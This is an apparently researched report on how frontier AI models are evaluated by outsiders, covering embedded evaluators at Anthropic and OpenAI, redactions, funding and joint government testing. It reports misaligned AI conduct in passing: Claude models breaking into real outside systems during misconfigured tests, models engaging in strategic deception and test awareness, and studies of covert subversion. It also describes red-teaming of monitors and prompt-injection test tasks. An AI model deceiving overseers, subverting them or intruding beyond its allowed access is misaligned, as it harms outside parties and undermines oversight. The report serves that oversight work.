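This result shows that a strong and carefully checked pattern in open-weight models can largely disappear when closed models are added. It comes from one benchmark of one skill, scored by language models, so it cannot show how often findings fail to carry over, and it does not test methods that use a model's internals. The comparison of solutions in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* was also unstable, in this case over time. In science and mathematics, it did no better than the baseline in four of the ten half-year periods tested.

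The study also ran into several common barriers. The researchers reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through an internal gateway that other universities may not have. An Anthropic safety filter blocked three biomedical fields, though this removed only 27 of 18,000 scores. They left out Gemini 3.6 Flash because its training data was recent enough to include the papers behind the test. Google's terms forbid using Gemini's output to build a competing model, so the researchers published the Gemini models' scores but withheld their hypotheses. Other researchers can therefore check the text from the open-weight models but not from Gemini.

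### Why missing results are not random

Developers choose which testers get early access, and testers choose models that they can afford and are allowed to examine. The tested models are therefore not a random sample, and the untested models may differ from them on average.

The published lists reflect these choices. METR lists 15 evaluation reports and marks 12 as partnerships, all covering models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three had no company involvement and cover open-weight models from DeepSeek or Qwen. Apollo Research lists 16 assessments, of which 12 concern OpenAI, three Anthropic and one Meta. Neither list includes a Google model, so they provide no information about Gemini 4 Carbon.

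METR has published no report on an open-weight model since June 2025, probably not for lack of money. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. METR may have preferred to spend its staff's time on the most capable models, or on reviewing developers' own risk reports, which it did several times in 2026.

Developers have legitimate reasons to be selective about testers, including security. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its public systems. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. But a developer could reasonably want to see good security before sharing an unreleased model.

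Selection can distort the published record even if every report is honest. Suppose 20% of models would do badly on some safety test, and a good result has an 80% chance of being published but a bad one only 40%. Then only 11% of the published results would be bad, about half the true rate.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction, since evaluators may seek out the models that worry them most. Evaluators do publish unfavourable findings. Apollo Research reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model it had previously studied, and that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of test awareness it had seen. The lists show which models were tested but not why, so it is unclear from them which bias is larger.

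### Reading an empty cell

An empty cell in a benchmark table means that a result was not reported, not that the model scored zero. Agarwal and Jain give four possible explanations: the developer may not have run the test, may have run it without disclosing the result, may have left it out for strategic reasons, or may have considered it inapplicable. The public record usually doesn't show which.

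In their own comparison, a missing score could lead a reader to badly misjudge the stronger models. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the best Indian model scored 90.6%, while the cell for the leading global models was empty because their developers no longer report the test, which has become too easy. On GPQA Diamond, which all the groups did report, the best global model scored 94.1% and the Indian one 78.7%.

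A cell may also be empty because one list lacks a test that is recorded elsewhere. Apollo Research's list of 6 August predates its September test of Astra, which appeared in OpenAI's system card. Apollo also had access to a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 but declined to give a formal assessment. It did not state a reason in its list, so readers cannot tell whether the obstacle was time, the quality of the evidence or something else.

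An empty cell is more informative when somebody was likely to fill it. In the example above, if an evaluator always runs the safety test, a model with no published result has a 43% chance of having done badly, up from 20%. If the evaluator tests only one model in ten, the chance is 21%, so the missing result is little evidence of a bad one.

A missing report is therefore most informative when the evaluator has regularly tested the developer's models before. METR published reports on GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol but had listed none on GPT-6 Astra by 20 November, eleven weeks after OpenAI began releasing it. The gap is a reason to ask both organisations what happened, but it is not evidence that Astra failed a test. METR may have lacked access, time or hard enough tasks, and one of its employees had meanwhile spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring.

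## Agreements that bring evaluators inside the developer

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside their companies. These embedded evaluators use a developer's internal systems and talk to its staff while working for another organisation. They get much deeper access, but their freedom to report is harder to negotiate because they see more that the company doesn't want published.

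### Testers, contractors and embedded evaluators

A pre-release tester usually gets brief API access to a nearly finished model and judges it by its behaviour. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 this way in September. It tested only whether the model could speed up AI research, and did not test its alignment (whether it keeps to its intended goals and limits). Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, and METR approved the final text, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

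Pre-release testers may not get to examine the version that customers receive. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, but the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

A paid contractor does work that the developer has ordered. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results. In the contract excerpts it published, OpenAI calls the tester a "Supplier", treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, and requires its written approval for any publication.

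Embedded evaluators may be paid or unpaid. Unlike the other two groups, they can read training records, ask staff about their decisions, and investigate problems that nobody thought to include in a test plan.

### From the September pledges to signed terms

On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators who could publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

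Anthropic was already working with METR. Three days before the pledge, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during misconfigured security tests. Anthropic had found three of them by July. Its staff found the fourth in August, when they were assembling transcripts for METR and noticed a set that their first search had missed. METR agreed to spend eight weeks investigating the incidents, according to The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026).

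The pledges proved harder to put into contracts than to make. On 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to anonymous sources in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at another developer while embedded.

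Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. These replies do not fully answer the concern, since a right to redact confidential information can amount to editorial control if the developer defines "confidential" broadly. One source said that Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators by 8 October.

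### Anthropic's terms of 15 October

A week later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR keeps the team separate from its other staff, so even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see the team's work.

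Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as it does not reveal the withheld information. METR had published its own proposal the day before, which asked for private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access.

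METR is in the highest of three tiers of evaluator access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The highest tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights.

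SecureBio, the biological-testing nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company assesses the dangers its models pose. After the review, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights.

The position of Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is less clear. In September, Anthropic named Faculty its first embedded evaluator and said the work would include model evaluations and adversarial testing. A month later, Anthropic said all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

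Anthropic compares embedding evaluators to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but concedes the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, while Anthropic chose METR, which agreed to come.

### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors a month later. Each has its own subject, and thezvi quotes the announcements at length.

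A team of six from Apollo Research is working inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion. The team will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo gets unreleased models, training checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), relevant training data, monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour. It had far less access in September, when it tested GPT-6 Astra for three days.

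METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

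Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models late in training. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access.

Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training runs, which would bring outsiders closer to white-box diagnostics than earlier tests of closed models did. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. The arrangement looks much like contract work to thezvi.

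Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for removals because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI must formally attest to anything Apollo learns only from conversations with employees before Apollo can publish it. If OpenAI refuses to attest to a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

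The attestation rule reasonably guards against employees misremembering something or speaking outside their expertise. But it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's account out of a report when Apollo has no other evidence for it. Readers would learn that something was missing but not what the employee had said.

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI, as the companies and Apollo announced them.

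| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, checkpoints, data and monitoring records |
| Staff | Encouraged to share information as with a colleague | Researchers who can provide context |
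| Use of conversations | No attestation rule announced | Attestation or independent confirmation needed |
| Permitted redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions |
| Response to redactions | May object publicly without revealing the content | May explain how they affect the conclusions |

Anthropic's terms are broader than OpenAI's and closer to what both chief executives pledged. Altman had promised employee-level access, but thezvi argues that OpenAI's agreements fall well short of that. The agreements are for short pilots, the assessors cannot use OpenAI's internal Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

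OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase and says it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. It has also said the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence of what deep access can achieve comes from a project that Anthropic and METR arranged before the pledge. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff and included some fifteen interviews. That comes to roughly 28 person-weeks, compared with about 100 for Apollo's six people if they work full time at OpenAI.

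METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

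Inside access mattered because Anthropic had not released some of the models. METR had scores for three that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that an analyst who saw only the public models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos.

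METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An outsider with only the public report could not have found this discrepancy.

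METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Deeper access, more redactions

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that it could state its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

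*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a smaller METR review from two weeks earlier, assessed another part of the August report under older terms. Those terms let Anthropic veto the whole review, but the company made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. The reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The November team had seen internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, so it had much more to say that Anthropic considered sensitive.

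Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In his statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR. The second reason is serious, but it applies to almost any detailed evidence on this subject. If developers always withhold evidence for that reason, the public will get only conclusions about AI speeding up AI research.

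The terms of 15 October might not have helped much. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whereas the newer terms let it redact only narrow categories of information. But Anthropic counts details of training and computing power as trade secrets, so those categories could cover much of the same evidence.

### Who chooses the evaluators and who pays them

Both companies choose their own evaluators. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that critics of this arrangement point to the conflicts of interest that accounting firms have had with the companies they audit, and that some want governments to do the evaluations instead.

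Funding differs widely between evaluators. METR takes no payment from AI companies and is funded by donations from individuals, foundations and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic, by contrast, will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

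Several evaluators have argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer it assesses. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic seems to be what they warn against. It also fits poorly with Anthropic's own criteria, which require evaluators to have no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Accenture is large enough that losing Anthropic's business might not threaten it, but the staff who run the joint group would still have a reason to keep Anthropic satisfied.

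Few evaluators could work under a rule against all payment. METR can refuse payment because donors have given it tens of millions of dollars. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model.

An evaluator that takes no payment from a developer can still have personal ties to it. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR grew out of an organisation led by Paul Christiano, a former housemate and colleague of Amodei's, and The Blaze also cites links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Such ties are a fair reason for disclosure, but The Blaze gives no example of a finding that they changed. In its November reports, METR criticised Anthropic's public risk report in the month the company planned to go public, which is some evidence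 of independence. However, the main finding supported Amodei's argument that AI was accelerating AI development, so Anthropic had some reason to welcome it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers while it was negotiating with outside assessors. A spokesperson said the researchers had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors.

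All three had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, according to thezvi. The two accounts could both be true, because an employee could break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something useful. It is unclear from the public statements what the researchers shared or whether they had permission.

Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious with evaluators, and interviews with staff are one of the main advantages of working inside the developer. A written list of what staff may tell an assessor would protect both sides. Balesni also wrote that he had asked colleagues why OpenAI was negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and that nobody had a good answer.

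### Can so few people oversee a developer?

A team of six can read only a small part of what a developer's models do. In September, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that Claude had reached the internet during tests and training. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At five minutes per flagged transcript, human review would have taken about 767,000 hours, or roughly 70 years for a team of six.

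Evaluators can instead check a random sample. If they read 3,000 transcripts, which would take only 250 hours, and find no incident, they can be 95% confident that incidents occur in fewer than about one transcript in 1,000. In a collection of 481 million, that rate would still allow up to about 481,000 transcripts with incidents. Random checks can therefore show that a problem is not common, but they are almost useless for finding four incidents in such a large collection.

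A small team is more useful for examining how the company itself searches. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and one employee each from METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. According to METR, the testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. This kind of work depends less on the number of people than on their skill and what the developer lets them try.

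### Temporary access and borrowed credibility

The companies entered these agreements voluntarily and can decline to renew them. OpenAI's assessments of Apollo's and Transluce's subjects will end within months even if they go well. An evaluator that hopes for a second contract may avoid harsh conclusions in the first, just as pre-release testers try to stay on good terms with developers.

A developer could end an agreement after a critical report. The usual reply to this concern is that doing so would embarrass the company. METR's reports on Anthropic are an early test, but it is too soon to tell whether criticism affects later access. Publication rights offer little protection if a developer stops providing new information, because the evaluator can then publish only what it already knows.

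Critics also fear that a developer will gain credibility from an evaluation that could not have uncovered its most serious problems. OpenAI can truthfully say that four outside organisations are examining its systems, and many people will not notice that METR's first assessment covers one training run. The best safeguard is for evaluators to state what they could not examine. Apollo has promised to report these gaps, and METR published its table of evidence. Nathan Calvin, who criticises the narrow scope, still considers the OpenAI projects reasonable if they lead to wider collaborations. The limited evidence so far supports him, since even a heavily redacted study of Anthropic corrected the company's public account.

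### Does embedding supply harder tests?

Access to a developer's offices does not give an evaluator harder tests. METR measured Anthropic's progress largely with the company's own index and benchmark scores. Using a developer's measures saves money and can bring otherwise secret tests into the assessment, but any weakness in those measures carries over into the result. Transluce's project at OpenAI is valuable because it examines the tests themselves.

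Embedding evaluators could make new tests easier to calibrate, because a developer has many training checkpoints and unreleased models close in strength to its flagship. Apollo will have access to selected checkpoints, but publishing item difficulties based on them might reveal information that OpenAI considers confidential. An embedded evaluator would also have to run any private test set on the developer's machines, with the same risk of leaks as in ordinary testing.

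Evaluators inside a company can also use evidence that requires no benchmark, such as employees' impressions, though it may be less reliable. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. Yet METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The figures measure different things, but the gap is a good reason not to treat employees' impressions as a measure of research progress.

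### Evaluators who were not chosen

Embedding other evaluators inside a developer does little to help ARC Prize, Epoch AI or a university group unless each gets its own agreement. Without one, they still face the same filters, prices and terms of service. They can learn from the embedded evaluators' reports, but redactions limit how much they can check or reuse.

New evaluators also get worse terms. Anthropic requires those in its lowest tier to get approval before publishing, so they have to build a relationship with the company before they can criticise it freely. This gives Anthropic time to see whether a newcomer protects confidential information, but favours organisations the company already knows. METR has agreements with both companies. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face in October, so the group of evaluators may grow, but the developer still decides who joins.

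## Pooled arrangements and legal rights of access

Most outside evaluators negotiate with each developer alone, pay for their own runs and keep their tests private. Eight evaluators working with five developers would need 40 separate agreements, but only 13 if they all dealt with one shared body. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) treat this as a coordination problem. They warn that without an intermediary, several groups may run similar tests while other risks go untested, and developers can choose the most lenient evaluator. Evaluators who already know people at the companies also get access more easily.

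Evaluators can share results, money, tests and labour, but the developer still decides whether to let them examine its model, unless a law takes that decision away.

### What sharing a run saves

Hugging Face's article on evaluation costs describes how a developer, a university group, an audit organisation and a journalist checking a leaderboard can each pay for much the same run. On PaperBench, at about $9,500 a run, four runs of one agent cost about $38,000. If one party ran the test and published its full transcripts, the other three would save about $28,500 between them, minus the cost of checking the transcripts.

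Some of this repetition is useful. The Frontier Model Forum lists confirming a developer's results among the purposes of outside assessment, and confirming a result requires running the evaluation again. Two runs would allow a basic check at half the cost of four. The four parties could also keep all four runs, agree on the settings beforehand and pool the results. Each would pay for one run and get the average of four, which has half the random error of a single run.

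The article claims that using each expensive run twice would save more money than every method of shortening benchmarks combined. This is doubtful for agent tests, because using a run twice halves the cost per user, while choosing tasks by past pass rates already cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The claim is more convincing for tests in which each run involves training a new model, because the article reports no general way to shorten those.

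### What sharing a private test risks

A good private test can cost far more to write than to run, so sharing one could save more than sharing results. But each additional holder is another place from which the questions can leak. Suppose each holder has the same chance *q* of leaking them in any year, independently of the others. With *h* holders, the chance of a leak within *y* years is

1 − (1 − *q*)^(*hy*)

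The table assumes *q* = 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Holders | Chance of a leak within one year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 26.1% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 45.5% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 70.2% |

Some holders are more careful than others. If a sixth holder with a 20% annual chance of a leak joined the five in the table, the one-year risk would rise from 9.6% to 27.7%. A developer whose servers have received the questions also counts as a holder, unless it actually deletes them.

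If five evaluators each wrote their own test, one leak would spoil only one test, but they would have to pay for five. Alternatively, one evaluator could hold a single test and run it for everyone. This keeps the risk of a leak low, but the others have to trust that evaluator's harness and marking.

### A common format for results

Evaluators can reuse each other's results only if the records show how each test was run. The EvalEval Coalition's project *Every Eval Ever* provides a common format for this. Each record describes one run: who carried it out, how they are related to the developer, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the settings, and what the scores mean. An optional second file contains the individual prompts, answers and scores.

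Converters translate the logs of three widely used harnesses into the format, and a validator checks each submission before it enters a public database. Contributors cannot alter a record once the project has accepted it. When two groups report different scores for the same model, the database keeps both and shows how the runs differed. The scores can differ widely. Meta's LLaMA 65B, for example, scored 63.7 on MMLU in one harness and 48.8 in another.

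By 4 May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 overall scores, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The project estimates that repeating those runs would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a deliberately conservative figure that excludes the extra cost of agent tests, repeated runs, failed attempts and human marking. Five companies built 23 of the 24 AI systems that appear most often in the database, which supports the complaint about duplicated effort.

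Many records lack the details needed to reuse them. Averaged across the 31 source formats, only 27% of entries name the platform that served the model, and 23% give the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's answers are. A reader who finds two different scores often can't tell whether the models, the settings or the servers caused the difference.

The project's researchers reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three models and compared the results with HELM's published ones, question by question. The detailed records let them find three explanations for differences that overall scores alone would not have revealed. On WikiFact, about 92% of the scores matched, and ordinary randomness in the models' answers could explain the rest. On a reasoning test, the published answers from the Pythia model were blank and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores.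 On a third benchmark, the two runs used different examples from the same dataset.

The database is less useful for flagship models, because it cannot supply a result for a model that no contributor could test. Publishing the detailed file would also spoil a private test, since the file can include the questions. A test-maker could instead publish an ID number for each question and whether each model passed it. Other evaluators could then use the Rasch model to estimate the questions' difficulty, which would help them find tasks of suitable difficulty for a new flagship, but outsiders could not check the marking.

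### Paying assessors from a common fund

Shared results reduce the cost of testing but do not change who pays the tester. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose an AI Assessment Fund that would collect money from the leading developers and choose and pay the assessors itself. A developer could no longer reward a friendly assessor with another contract. They cite the American energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from it and ignored signs of fraud.

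Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels of the time ($19 billion to $100 billion per company). By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, $10 million would pay for 17 to 33 audits at the lowest of their four assurance levels, or at most ten at the second-lowest. These sums are realistic for the field, given that METR alone announced about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026.

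An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would set criteria for assessors, including a record of similar work and good security, and approve their methods. Assessors who worked with only one company would have to rotate after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for reporting interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

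They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial money and bring the founding companies together, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. This is practical because the forum already has the members and some experience of grant-making, but it would also let the companies under assessment shape the fund at the start. Contributions would be voluntary, so a company unhappy with its assessments could stop paying. It could also pay less by classifying less of its spending as general-purpose AI.

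The fund would not solve the problem of access. Koivula and Tlaie say that assessors need sufficient access and suggest secure testing environments, but an assessor with a grant but no access agreement still could not test an unreleased model. For the longer term, they want formal accreditation, liability laws, and insurers who charge less to companies with credible assessments. They acknowledge that insurance may be the hardest of these to arrange, because the harms could be global and insurers are used to more local risks such as car accidents.

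### A consortium to assign evaluations

Gruetzemacher and colleagues would centralise more than the money. Their consortium would bring together developers, evaluators and governments, set standards, and decide which evaluator examines which model. A developer would apply before training a model, and the consortium would then handle the application in stages:

1. It classifies the planned model as "frontier" or "fringe", mainly by the amount of computing its training will use. Fringe models are advanced but no longer at the limit of what developers can build.
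2. It assigns frontier models to specially certified evaluators, who look for unexpected dangerous abilities throughout training. Fringe models get equally strict tests, but evaluators can use established methods and perhaps automate them.
3. It divides the work by risk, so that one evaluator might examine cyberattacks and another deception.
4. Each evaluator reports its findings and recommends approving or rejecting the model.
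5. If someone finds a new danger, the consortium alerts other developers and evaluators and updates its standards.

Assigning evaluators in this way would stop developers from choosing a lenient one. The consortium could also set the price of each kind of evaluation to give evaluators a reason to cover neglected risks. However, setting prices could conflict with American antitrust law, which also applies to nonprofits. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest an exception might be possible.

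They also considered keeping evaluators anonymous, so that no developer could punish one for a bad report. They doubted this would work, because people in the field know each other. Their list of outside evaluators of large-scale AI risks in September 2023, which they did not claim was complete, had only six entries. With so few evaluators, a developer could easily guess who had tested its model for deception.

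The consortium's funding is also unsettled. It could come from developers' fees, government subsidies or both, and each source would bring its own pressure. One model is CERN, the European physics laboratory, where member states pay according to the size of their economies but have one vote each. Richer members have at times sought influence in proportion to their payments, mostly without success.

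The proposal is most persuasive on duplication and lenient evaluators, and least developed on why a leading developer would join. A company that joined would give up its current power to choose its own testers and limit what they see. It would probably join only under some kind of legal obligation.

### Joint testing by governments

The closest existing counterpart is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It has published three joint testing exercises. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the second, which examined how well models' safeguards work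 in languages from Cantonese to Telugu.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third exercise, which tested AI agents. Singapore's institute led the tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK institute led the cybersecurity tests. The fraud and leakage part had 158 tasks, adapted mostly from public benchmarks. In some, the agent was told to do something harmful, such as find a fake passport. In others, the task was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. An agent failed the second kind of task if it refused outright, because a safe agent should ignore the hidden instruction and finish the job.

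Two agents attempted the tasks in English and eight other languages, for a total of 2,844 attempts if both agents attempted every task in every language. Two other language models marked the attempts, and human annotators then checked them. Singapore ran the main tests and wrote the annotation guide, while participating institutes supplied native speakers. Pooling clearly helped, because few institutes could find staff to check an agent's work in Farsi, Kiswahili, Korean and Telugu.

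The exercise did little to measure flagship models. Its report calls the two agents Model A and Model B and says that the exercise was mainly meant to learn how to test agents, not to assess their capabilities. The agents used simulated tools, which prevented real harm but made the tests less realistic. The United States, home to the developers of most flagship models, is a member of the network but is not listed among the participants in the second or third exercise.

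### Who controls a joint test

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied how the ten members divided the work in all three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Some other members also ran models, including Australia in two exercises. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in the third exercise.

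Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises. It first annotated answers in Kiswahili, then wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks and the tools for them. But there is no record of Kenya running a model in either exercise. The lead institute ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with its own instruments. The automated marking in the third exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people best placed to notice the Kiswahili errors therefore had little control over the marking.

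National wealth does not fully explain this division, because Canada has no documented model runs either. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the records cannot show whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles or had no alternative. A member may also have run models that the reports don't mention.

Their study of twelve African evaluation projects found a similar pattern. African teams that designed a test but did not control the computing, funding and model access for it never achieved more than partial independence. Only two projects, Sunbird and SAfriSenti, controlled both the design and the resources, and both rated high for independence. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the definition of independence already includes the ability to run and repeat a test. Still, it shows that an evaluator can contribute substantially to a joint test and be unable to repeat it alone.

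Adan and colleagues want each participant to lead at least one part of a joint test, receive direct access to the models, and keep the right to publish separately and reuse the tools. These conditions would make joint tests more valuable to smaller institutes, but more organizations would hold the test questions, so the conditions suit public tests better than private ones.

### Shared guidance for evaluators

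The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has also begun to write common guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, when members met in Seoul that summer. The document is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic marking. It tells them to check whether a benchmark is saturated before using it on a frontier model, compare a sample of automatic marks with human ones, and record each change they make during elicitation.

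This advice could make results from different evaluators easier to compare, so fewer would need repeating. However, the document does not explain how to build a new test, and it leaves most of the special problems of testing agents to other publications, though these are two of the main difficulties with flagship models. It also leaves open whether a cheaper, reduced version of a test counts as good practice, which matters most to the evaluators with the least money.

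Members have not settled how much to share. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about aims and methods, except for dangerous material such as biological or cybersecurity questions and details of successful attacks on safeguards. Those exceptions cover many of the tests governments care about most, so pooling will probably remain easiest for less sensitive tests.

### Developers testing each other

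In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some safeguards relaxed. Both companies published their findings in August. The exchange subjected each company's models to tests their developer had not designed, and neither company had to hand over its weights.

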